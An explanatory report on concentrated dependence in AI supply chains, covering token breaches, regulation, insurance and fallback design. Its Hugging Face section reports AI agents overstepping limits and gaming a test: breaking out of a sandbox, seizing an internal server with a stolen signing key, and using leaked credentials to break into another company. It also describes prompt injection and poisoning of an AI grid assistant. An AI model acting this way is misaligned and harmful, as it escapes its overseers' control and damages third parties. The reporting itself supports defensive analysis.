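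The assistant's maker keeps the dentist's tokens on its own servers so that the assistant can work while she is busy with patients, as Agarwal of the security company Averlon explains. The maker is a single point of failure because those servers also hold every other user's tokens. If 10,000 people each connect six accounts, one break-in at the maker can open 60,000 accounts without anyone breaking into Google or the other services. This can happen with any connected app, but a calendar app needs access only to the calendar, while an assistant that plans a business trip may also need email, documents and a payment card.

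The risk to a company grows with each app its staff connect. In a hypothetical example, if a company has 30 connected apps and each independently has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 26%.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. According to The Record, it typically connects to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

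The breach began with Drift's owner, Salesloft. According to the company's explanation, reported in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, an intruder had access to its account on the code-sharing site GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered the cloud systems behind Drift and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

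SecurityWeek (2025) reports that Salesloft blamed the breach on the GitHub break-in, not on a weakness in Drift. Nothing in this account involves fooling the chat model. The same tokens would have been just as useful to the intruder if they had belonged to an ordinary contact form, so the AI model did not cause the breach, even though an AI product was involved.

Google's investigators found that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing.

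The investigators concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the records, the intruder searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Customer records can contain such secrets because people paste them into support requests.

Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its website, published a timeline of how the breach affected it. The intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days measuring how much data the account held and how quickly that data could be copied. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 tokens for its own services in that text.

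| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 August | The theft of Salesforce data begins, if not earlier |
| 17 August | The intruder copies Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 26 to 29 August | Cloudflare replaces the 104 tokens |
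| 28 August | Google confirms that the intruder also stole Drift Email tokens |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Revoking Drift's tokens shut the intruder out of Salesforce, but the intruder had stolen Cloudflare's support cases three days earlier. Those cases contained 104 other tokens that the revocation did not affect, and the intruder had at least nine days to find and use them. Cloudflare saw no suspicious activity involving those tokens.

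A breach like this can widen at each step. The intruder went from one GitHub account to tokens for hundreds of companies, and one of those companies' records contained its own customers' keys. There is little evidence of how often the intruder managed to use such keys. On 9 August, three days before getting into Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder tested a Cloudflare customer's token, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests another Drift customer as one possibility.

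Salesloft at first said the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection. The investigators now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

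Salesloft replaced the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected a service with a separate key had to cancel that key at the service themselves. When Salesloft took Drift offline, all customers lost the product, including those whose data nobody had touched. The shared connection was therefore a single point of failure for both the customers' data and the chat service.

#### An AI tool the company never bought

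A company can be exposed through an AI product it has not bought. Vercel (2026), a web hosting company, traces its April 2026 breach to Context.ai, an AI tool used by one of its employees. Context.ai's *Security Update* says that Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings seem to have let the employee do this. An intruder who had broken into Context.ai then appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

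Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker did not need to get past a second login check, because the token was valid. Connections like this often stay active long after an employee sets them up, and central security teams rarely notice them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

AI agents carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

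The agents then inferred that Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI's August technical report says the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, 14 of them in a single public dataset. The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its servers, where they obtained some of the company's own credentials. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

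Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the same events from the victim's side. The company had detected an intrusion by autonomous agents but did not know whose they were. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, advised users to replace theirs, and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The apparent lack of tampering limited the damage considerably, since many other organisations download those models.

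The day after that announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its own role three days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the breach.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. Since May, agents had been leaving one another messages on the internal software server. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about the agents' activity but let the test continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging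 Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

The agents also used accounts on four other services, in two cases only to read data. OpenAI has seen no evidence of wider damage to those services. The breach therefore reached several organisations, but it did not become a self-copying infection like those in the agent experiments.

Accounts differ on how much of this was new. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy, and that once they could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. The two accounts are compatible, because AI agents caused this breach, unlike the one at Salesloft, but exploited the kinds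 of weaknesses that human intruders also use.

#### The dispute over "rogue"

Many headlines said the agents had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" because the system did what it was asked to do and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word in a limited sense because hacking another company went far beyond what OpenAI had intended, but he does not think the agents developed malicious goals.

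Some critics think the word shifts blame away from OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools stresses that people chose to switch off the safeguards. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the breach an example of negligence.

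In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom considers it misleading to deny that the agents went rogue. They kept the goal OpenAI had given them, but he considers the case closely analogous to a classic thought experiment about AI. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told NPR that no language model had previously shown so much autonomy in hacking.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about whether an agent needs a goal of its own to count as rogue and how much blame belongs to the people who ran the test. Whether the agent is called rogue makes little difference to a user who left a credential on a public page, because any agent or person who found the credential could have used it.

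### Recognising people and agents

Every access token starts with somebody proving who they are. A new bank customer may do this remotely, by photographing a passport and then filming her own face. If she loses her password, the bank may repeat the check or phone her. AI-generated faces, voices and documents could fool these checks. A successful fake gives an attacker a real account with valid credentials, so the attacker's later activity won't look like a break-in.

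Fakes can become more dangerous just by becoming cheaper to make. Even if a check wrongly accepted only 1% of them, an attacker who could afford 100 independent attempts would probably get at least one through.

Making the check stricter can turn away more genuine customers. If it rejects 99% of fakes and 1% of real people, and one applicant in 1,000 is a fake, about 91% of the applicants it rejects are genuine. When banks use the same software from a shared supplier, a fake that passes one bank's check may pass at all of them.

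Websites similarly struggle to tell a customer's authorised agent from an impostor. The label that identifies an automated browser is weak evidence of identity. Gundelach and colleagues found that removing it was often enough to get past the bot filters they tested. An impostor could just as easily add the label of a well-known shopping assistant.

A signed request is much harder to fake, because only the company that runs the agent should have the signing key. But the signature shows only which company sent the agent, not whether the customer wanted this purchase or whether the agent is acting on a prompt injection from the last page it read.

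Agents that share credentials are harder to tell apart. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had given many agents the same login to its software server, so no one could tell from the login alone which agent had sent a request.

AI providers also struggle to recognise who is using their models. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, it first sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. This briefly delayed Hugging Face's response to the attack, and it had to run GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers instead.

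### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Signed requests rely on digital signatures, and so do browsers when they check that they have reached a real bank's website and not an imitation. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Working out the private key from the public one requires solving a very hard mathematical problem. In RSA, an older method that is still common, the problem is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a large number in the public key. This is easy for a small number like 15, but the numbers that protect websites usually have more than 600 digits.

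Anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner. The agents in OpenAI's tests did this when they obtained a signing key for the internal software server and used it to make themselves administrators. A weakness in the mathematics behind signatures could let an attacker forge them without stealing a key.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently. The mathematics itself is at fault, not any one program, so the weaknesses are as old as the methods.

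The nonpublic cryptography results from OpenAI and Anthropic do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST chose the methods in these standards to withstand future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics. The two companies also say they see no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) takes their statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent.

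The companies have not named the affected algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They consulted the US government on what to disclose. If they named an algorithm, attackers would know where to look, possibly years before everyone could replace it. But without a name, other organisations can't tell which of their systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests they consider the weaknesses serious.

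US agencies had already referred to the discoveries in two notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the National Security Agency, in a notice it issued alone, warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both assessments could be right, because if the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, a spy who has recorded secret messages could read them years later. That risk matters far more to an intelligence agency than to most of the public.

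The December weaknesses are separate from Anthropic's published work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic also recently released papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about vast grids of points and underlies several post-quantum standards. The joint statement describes the new weaknesses as unrelated to those papers. Confusing the weaknesses with this research could lead people to distrust the post-quantum standards that governments are asking them to adopt.

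### Failure through a shared algorithm

A mathematical flaw in a widely used algorithm is a common-cause failure that affects every program that uses the algorithm correctly, no matter who wrote the program or which computers it runs on. Most shared failures leave some systems unaffected. For example, CrowdStrike's update did not affect computers that ran Linux, and a website could avoid Cloudflare's outage by using another network. But a backup supplier gives no protection against a flawed algorithm if it uses the same one, so beta in the beta-factor model would be 1 for this kind of failure.

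The usual repairs don't work either. Engineers can undo a bad update by restoring the previous version, but every earlier version of the algorithm has the same flaw. Issuing new keys helps after a theft, but an attacker who can work out private keys from public ones can do the same to the new keys.

Even so, the systems would not necessarily all fail on the same day, because an attack may be possible but expensive. If working out each key cost $1 million in computing, again an invented figure, attackers would ignore most websites and concentrate on the most valuable keys. These include the keys of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for which key belongs to which website. Anyone who could forge the authority's signature could impersonate any site to visitors whose browsers trust that authority. A single broken key could therefore have a very large failure domain, even if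 breaking every key would be unaffordable.

AI did not create these flaws, but it has changed how soon somebody finds such flaws. So far, no outage or theft has a proven link to the December discoveries. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already moving to new algorithms and needs to know whether they are sound. His argument holds only if AI does not undermine all of the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

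Moving to a new algorithm could cause outages, much as urgent patches have. Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm, so a bank that switches off the old one too early may lock out customers with old phones and suppliers with old equipment. But if the bank continues to accept the old algorithm, attackers can keep exploiting its flaw. To switch safely, the bank must first find every system that still depends on the old algorithm, including those at other companies.

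## Maps of digital dependence and expert assessments of critical services

A bank that wants to find every system still using an old algorithm needs a dependency map, a record of which services rely on which others and for what. A complete map would include the bank's suppliers, their suppliers and so on, and probably no bank has one. Instead, people build partial maps from several kinds of record, and experts use their judgement where records are missing.

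### How to make a map

The most detailed record is a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. In 2021 the US Commerce Department set out the minimum contents of such a list, including each component's supplier, version and dependencies on other components. When the React flaw became public in December 2025, a shop with a good list could have checked within minutes whether its website used React. But the list covers only components inside the program. Cloudflare's network carries traffic to the shop's website without being part of its software, so the list would not have shown that the shop was exposed to the outage that followed.

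A list of what an AI system depends on must also include its model, the data behind the model, the documents it searches and the company that runs it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, finds that tools for making these lists are still immature. Operators therefore cannot fully list what their AI systems depend on. Even a complete list would mainly show where each component came from and whether anyone had altered it, which does not prove that the system behaves safely.

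Other maps show how a model is linked to its training data and to the products built on it. Stanford University's Ecosystem Graphs is a public collection of such links, including the one between Microsoft's search engine Bing and OpenAI's GPT-4. It covers only links that somebody has made public, so if there is a private link between the Google and Writer models that made almost identical mistakes, the collection will not show it.

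Researchers can also measure a network from outside, without anyone's permission. Gundelach and colleagues looked up the addresses of a million domains and showed how much of the web sits behind Cloudflare. Lookups like this can't detect the traffic between a website's servers and other companies. When a bank's server sends a customer's question to an AI company, for example, the connection doesn't appear in public address records.

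Insurers need a map because they may have to pay many claims at once. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of losing the full amount to an AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays an average of $10 million a year, and its payments exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose that 600 of the firms use the same AI model, and that their 1% risk comes entirely from a defect that would hit them all at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but about once a century the insurer pays at least $600 million, and in other years it pays only about $4 million. Until the year of the defect, its claims record would probably look better than before.

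To spot this in advance, the insurer has to know which customers use which model, and most insurers do not seem to know. Trout and colleagues report that the great majority of AI agent risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability that cover AI failures without mentioning or pricing them.

### Supplier registers in the EU and the UK

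Financial regulators can order firms to name their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for computing and communications services. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which of these suppliers are critical. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* explains that the authorities first collected data from the registers, then considered, among other things, how much essential financial activity depends on a supplier and whether firms could replace it.

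The EU's list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA has 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, alongside data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists. No specialist AI developer is on the list. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said such developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

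Supervisors still have some visibility into AI models even though OpenAI and Anthropic are not designated suppliers. Google makes its own models, and all three big cloud companies sell access to models from other developers. A bank therefore has a designated supplier in the chain if it uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, but not if it buys the same model directly from Anthropic.

Designation lets an overseer demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control these powers give EU regulators over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

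The list also has gaps. The authorities published it on 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's bot-filter outage, and Cloudflare was not on it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says that some missing suppliers arguably meet the criteria, and cites that day's outage as a sign of how much firms rely on the wider supplier network. It suggests that supervisors could reach suppliers' suppliers by checking how the designated companies manage their subcontractors.

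The UK's list is shorter. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical third parties* defines a critical third party as a supplier whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury makes the designations, and the first four, for Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that on 17 November the Treasury added the asset manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg, and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payment and other financial technology.

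None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Earlier in 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated before the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). So far the Treasury has designated the cloud companies. It expects the total to stay small. Regulators oversee only the services that the financial system relies on.

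The two regimes also draw on different records. UK firms will not have to give regulators more detailed information about their suppliers until 2027, so the Treasury chose its first nine suppliers without it. Under both regimes, a bank remains responsible for the risks from its own suppliers, whether or not they are listed.

### Two banks, two AI vendors and one cloud

A small example shows why the suppliers' suppliers matter. Bank A uses an AI system from Vendor X to check payments for fraud, and Bank B uses one from Vendor Y. Both vendors run their systems on Cloud Z. In the map below, each arrow points from a service to one it needs.

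| What the map records | The map |
|---|---|
| Direct suppliers only | Bank A → Vendor X and, separately, Bank B → Vendor Y |
| Suppliers' suppliers as well | Bank A → Vendor X → Cloud Z ← Vendor Y ← Bank B |

If the map shows only direct suppliers, the banks look independent. A regulator who counted each supplier's customers would find that each vendor serves one bank, so neither vendor would look critical. Cloud Z would not appear on the map because neither bank has a contract with it, even though it is the only supplier whose failure would stop the fraud checks at both banks.

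The error in the estimated risk can be large. If each vendor's system is down 0.5% of the time and the cloud causes a fifth of that downtime, both banks will lose their fraud checks together for about 9 hours a year, but someone who saw only the direct suppliers would expect about 13 minutes.

Neither bank has been careless. Had they compared notes, they would have found that they used different vendors and might reasonably have felt safer.

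The map also has to record what each link is for and whether it can be replaced quickly. If Bank B used its AI system only to draft emails, the same outage would inconvenience the bank without halting its payments. If Vendor Y could switch at once to a second cloud, its link to Cloud Z would no longer be a single point of failure. Form3, one of the nine UK suppliers, says it runs its services on several clouds at once for a similar reason.

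In their DORA registers, firms need to record only the subcontractors that underpin services for a critical or important function. A fraud check would presumably qualify, but an assistant that a bank bought as a minor convenience might not, even if staff now depend on it.

### Power grids and other critical infrastructure

Most sectors have no register like DORA's, so experts have to work from published research. The CSIRO review covers energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 sources, mostly from 2015 to January 2026, and kept 226. They examined each one using a fixed set of 50 questions and grouped the findings under five dimensions of risk. A source could count towards more than one.

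| Dimension | What it covers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways into a system through its data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | The spread of AI-related failures from one system to others | 23 |
| Control authority | Whether people can still take control when something goes wrong | 40 |
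| Response capacity | Whether organisations can detect, contain and recover from a failure | 35 |

Only about a tenth of the sources deal with spread between systems, the dimension most relevant to fragility. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on it "comparatively sparse" and say this is because such cascades are hard to observe and their causes are hard to confirm. They also warn that the counts reflect how much people have published, not how often failures happen. The small number could mean that AI-related cascades are rare or that nobody can observe them.

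The review illustrates the five dimensions with a scenario about an electricity grid. A company that runs a transmission network uses an AI assistant from an outside vendor to sort incidents and support its operators' decisions. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. Later, when the grid is under stress, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator who is short of time accepts it.

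The damage then spreads because the action puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the system, and because other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the diagnosis. It may also be unclear whether the vendor or the grid company is responsible for fixing the problem.

The early steps are believable, since planted web pages have misled AI search products in much the same way. The later ones are harder to judge. Grids have automatic protection meant to contain an operator's mistake, but in the scenario the action might change the protection settings themselves. Thapa and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration and do not estimate the probability of any step.

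The review gives several reasons why AI could make cascades in infrastructure worse. Software can connect systems that engineers have kept physically apart. A failure that once took hours to spread might spread as fast as automated systems make decisions, leaving operators little time to intervene. Companies in different sectors may also rely on the same model, which puts them in the same position as the two banks. Automatic protection systems that use AI could also react to one another and amplify a disturbance they are supposed to dampen. Each of these is plausible, but the review describes the evidence as thin.

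### Systemic risk in EU law

A law that targets systemic risk has to define it. Hacker and colleagues compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them: the harm is widespread, it damages society beyond the sum of individual losses, it may be irreversible, and it spreads through connections too complex to predict fully.

They also distinguish four levels at which AI can create such a risk. The first is a single model that many services use, and the second is several models that fail together. The third is a model built into a large online platform. Their example from communications is Grok, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. The fourth is a model built into an institution, such as a police force that uses biased predictions to decide where to send officers.

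Hacker and colleagues then tested two EU laws against these criteria. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They consider this too narrow because it is based on the model itself and not on what depends on it. The rule could miss a small model deep inside critical infrastructure but would cover a huge model that few organisations rely on.

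They prefer the older Digital Services Act, which places its systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users indicates dependence better than computing power does, but only roughly, because tens of millions of people may use a website they could easily do without, while firms may be unable to operate without a payment system their customers have never heard of.

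Neither law would do much about Cloud Z, which is not a general-purpose model and need not be a public platform. DORA could apply to it, because DORA covers suppliers, but only those that serve financial firms. It would not apply to two hospitals that shared a cloud in the same way.

One problem with the four criteria is their breadth. Hacker and colleagues apply them to large-scale discrimination, false statements by AI models and environmental damage as well as to breakdowns. A lending model that unfairly rejects thousands of people does serious harm, but the banking system can keep working. Financial regulators have usually kept the term "systemic risk" for threats to the stability of the system as a whole. Hacker and colleagues cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who found that different disciplines can legitimately identify systemic risks in incompatible ways, with no agreed method for choosing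 between them.

### Assessments by financial authorities and insurers

The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to the operational risks of companies and public authorities. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature in the same issue, examines this problem for banks and asset managers.

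The feature draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), it finds that AI could expose firms to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks. For example, one bank might score borrowers with the same model that another uses to detect fraud, so an outage would affect both. The feature also cautions that the surveys are not directly comparable, because their definitions of AI, questions and respondents differ. It calls for better data on how firms use AI and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

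Incident records give the worry some support. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, gives a higher share, a third, from the first annual report under DORA. The two figures are compatible because the first covers cyber incidents at banks and the second covers reported technology failures. Neither measures how many of the incidents involved AI, or how many firms a typical supplier's failure affected.

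Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, took a more theoretical approach in ESRB (2025), considering how the properties of AI interact with known sources of systemic risk. In SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a shorter version of their report, they explain that the rapid spread of AI justifies such an assessment even though AI's longer-term effect on the economy is uncertain.

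Authorities broadly agree that AI supply is concentrated, but it is less clear what a single bank can do about it. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the ECB advises firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies and to prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* quotes minutes in which a group of financial leaders convened by the Bank of England concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", especially in models and computing power, where alternatives can be scarce.

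If the UK group is right, the ECB's advice will be hard to follow, since a second vendor may rely on the same cloud or model as the first. The first half of the advice, mapping suppliers' suppliers, is still useful because it will at least show a bank whether its backup has the same dependency.

Insurers, who have money at stake, are more optimistic in some ways. Trout and colleagues think insurers could explicitly cover AI agents by 2030, with limits in the billions of dollars. They base this on market data, surveys and the history of earlier kinds of insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company led their report, and other contributors work for insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so many of them would benefit from a large market in AI insurance.

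They are optimistic only if insurers first pool incident data and model losses that occur together. Until then, they suggest that insurers exclude risks they cannot yet handle, such as losses from the failure of an AI model provider that many customers depend on. Insurance would then cover an individual company's mishaps but not the shared failure that worries the ECB.

Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, but the gap suggests that underwriters are relying on controls that many customers lack.

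In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a general slowdown. Insurers could make this worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. When they did this with terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, construction projects froze and aircraft were grounded. Trout and colleagues do not estimate how likely this worst case is.

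### What maps miss

Dependence on AI can change faster than anyone updates a register of suppliers. A bank might spend months choosing a payment provider and then keep it for ten years. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI agent chooses its tools while it works and can recruit other AI systems to help. If the bank uses such an agent, its list of suppliers could become incomplete within hours.

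Some of the links are secret. In a legal analysis, Reed and colleagues argue that no company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of how the system works. Each knows about some of the risks, but commercial confidentiality probably keeps it from sharing what it knows. (Microsoft, which is part of many such chains, funded the research.) The terms on which Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI are known from a stock-market filing, but a supplier that never sells shares to the public could keep such terms secret.

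Some risks arise only when two companies' products work together, and both companies may miss these risks until a customer combines the products. Asking every company to disclose what it knows would therefore not be enough.

Staff also use AI without telling anyone, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. An engineer at a water company might paste an error message into a public chatbot, or ask it to write a short program that then runs for years. There is no contract for this use, so it doesn't appear in the register. Vercel's breach began in a similar way.

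Because of these gaps, any map understates the size of the real network and probably its concentration, since staff who choose their own chatbot are likely to choose one of the few famous ones. An employer can search its network traffic for connections to AI services, but it will miss employees who use AI on a personal phone.

A complete map could also help attackers. Someone who wanted to stop the fraud checks at both banks would learn from it to attack Cloud Z rather than the banks or the vendors. Thapa and colleagues are similarly concerned that power companies' descriptions of the grid's layout could leak through the AI tools that store or process them. The EU publishes the names of its 19 critical suppliers but keeps the firms' registers confidential. Confidentiality denies attackers a list of targets, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the authorities chose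 the right 19.

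## Measures that limit, contain and repair failures

The right measure depends on how a failure would spread. If two banks discover that their fraud checks run on the same cloud, adding a second supplier helps against a fault in that cloud. It does little against an overload that moves from one supplier to the next, and it doesn't limit what an attacker can do with a stolen access token.

### Separate suppliers and working fallbacks

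A backup protects against a common-cause failure if it does not share the cause. To check this for an AI service, the buyer has to ask the main and backup vendors what would take their services down, not just which models they use. The drawbacks of a second vendor are a second contract, a second round of testing and one more company that holds the buyer's data and keys.

Separation helped in Cloudflare's outage of December 2025, when websites on the newer version of its proxy stayed up.

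Switching AI models is harder than switching electricity suppliers, because the replacement behaves differently. Instructions tuned for one model may produce wrongly formatted answers from another, which other software then rejects. The replacement can also be less secure. AgentWorm succeeded about twice as often with the least resistant model as with the most resistant, so a company that switched models in an emergency could double its exposure to such an attack without noticing. One answer is to continuously send the standby model a small share of real work, perhaps 5%, and compare the results. This costs more, but it lets the company find the differences before an emergency.

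A fallback without AI avoids these problems if it can handle the workload. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments an hour when its AI fraud check fails. Fixed rules can approve 90% of them, such as small payments to people the customer has paid before. That leaves 1,000 an hour for staff, who can check only 200, so 4,000 payments are waiting after five hours. The bank could train more staff, loosen the rules or warn customers that large payments will be late, but it needs to choose before the outage.

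### Stopping a cascade

Automatic retries are a common way for a small failure to become an overload. Suppose a program tries each failed request up to three more times. If half of all attempts fail, each request leads to 1.875 attempts on average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125). If every attempt fails, each request leads to four. The attempts multiply when several programs in a chain retry. If a phone app, the app's server and the AI provider's gateway each retry three times, one tap can lead to 64 requests to the model.

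Engineers can limit the extra load from retries by making programs wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that they do not all retry at the same moment. They can also cap total retries, for example at 10% of normal traffic, however bad the failure is. With a cap, some requests will fail that another attempt would have saved.

A circuit breaker goes further and stops calls to a service that keeps failing. It might block calls after half of those in the past ten seconds have failed, wait 30 seconds, then let one through as a test. This gives the service time to recover, but it also blocks customer requests that would have succeeded. Load shedding, in which an overloaded service refuses some requests so that it can complete the rest, has a similar drawback. Operators can reduce the harm by deciding in advance which requests to refuse first, for example overnight report-writing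 before a hospital's queries.

The harm from missing limits is well documented, since retries made outages worse at both OpenAI and Cloudflare. The benefit of having limits is harder to measure because companies rarely publish reports on cascades that a circuit breaker stopped.

Every check also needs a planned response to its own failure. The best choice varies:

| Check | A sensible response when it breaks | Main cost |
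|---|---|---|
| Bot filter on a public website | Keep the last good file; if there is none, let visitors in | More bots get through |
| Login to a company's internal systems | Block | Staff cannot work |
| List of cancelled access tokens | Keep the last good copy for a few minutes, then block | A thief may have a few extra minutes |
| Fraud check on payments | Pass small payments and hold large ones | Some fraud and some delays |

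Failing open is risky because an attacker who can crash the check can then bypass it. A website owner may accept this risk for a shop's front page but not for its administration page. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026), a log of changes to the company's firewall, describes an October 2026 feature that lets customers set rules for handling a request when certain detections fail, including the one for prompt injection.

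### Containing a compromise

Isolation lowers the reproduction number from the agent experiments by reducing an infected agent's contacts, and quick detection and revocation lower it by shortening the time the agent stays active. Narrow permissions may not slow the spread, but they limit the damage a compromised agent can do.

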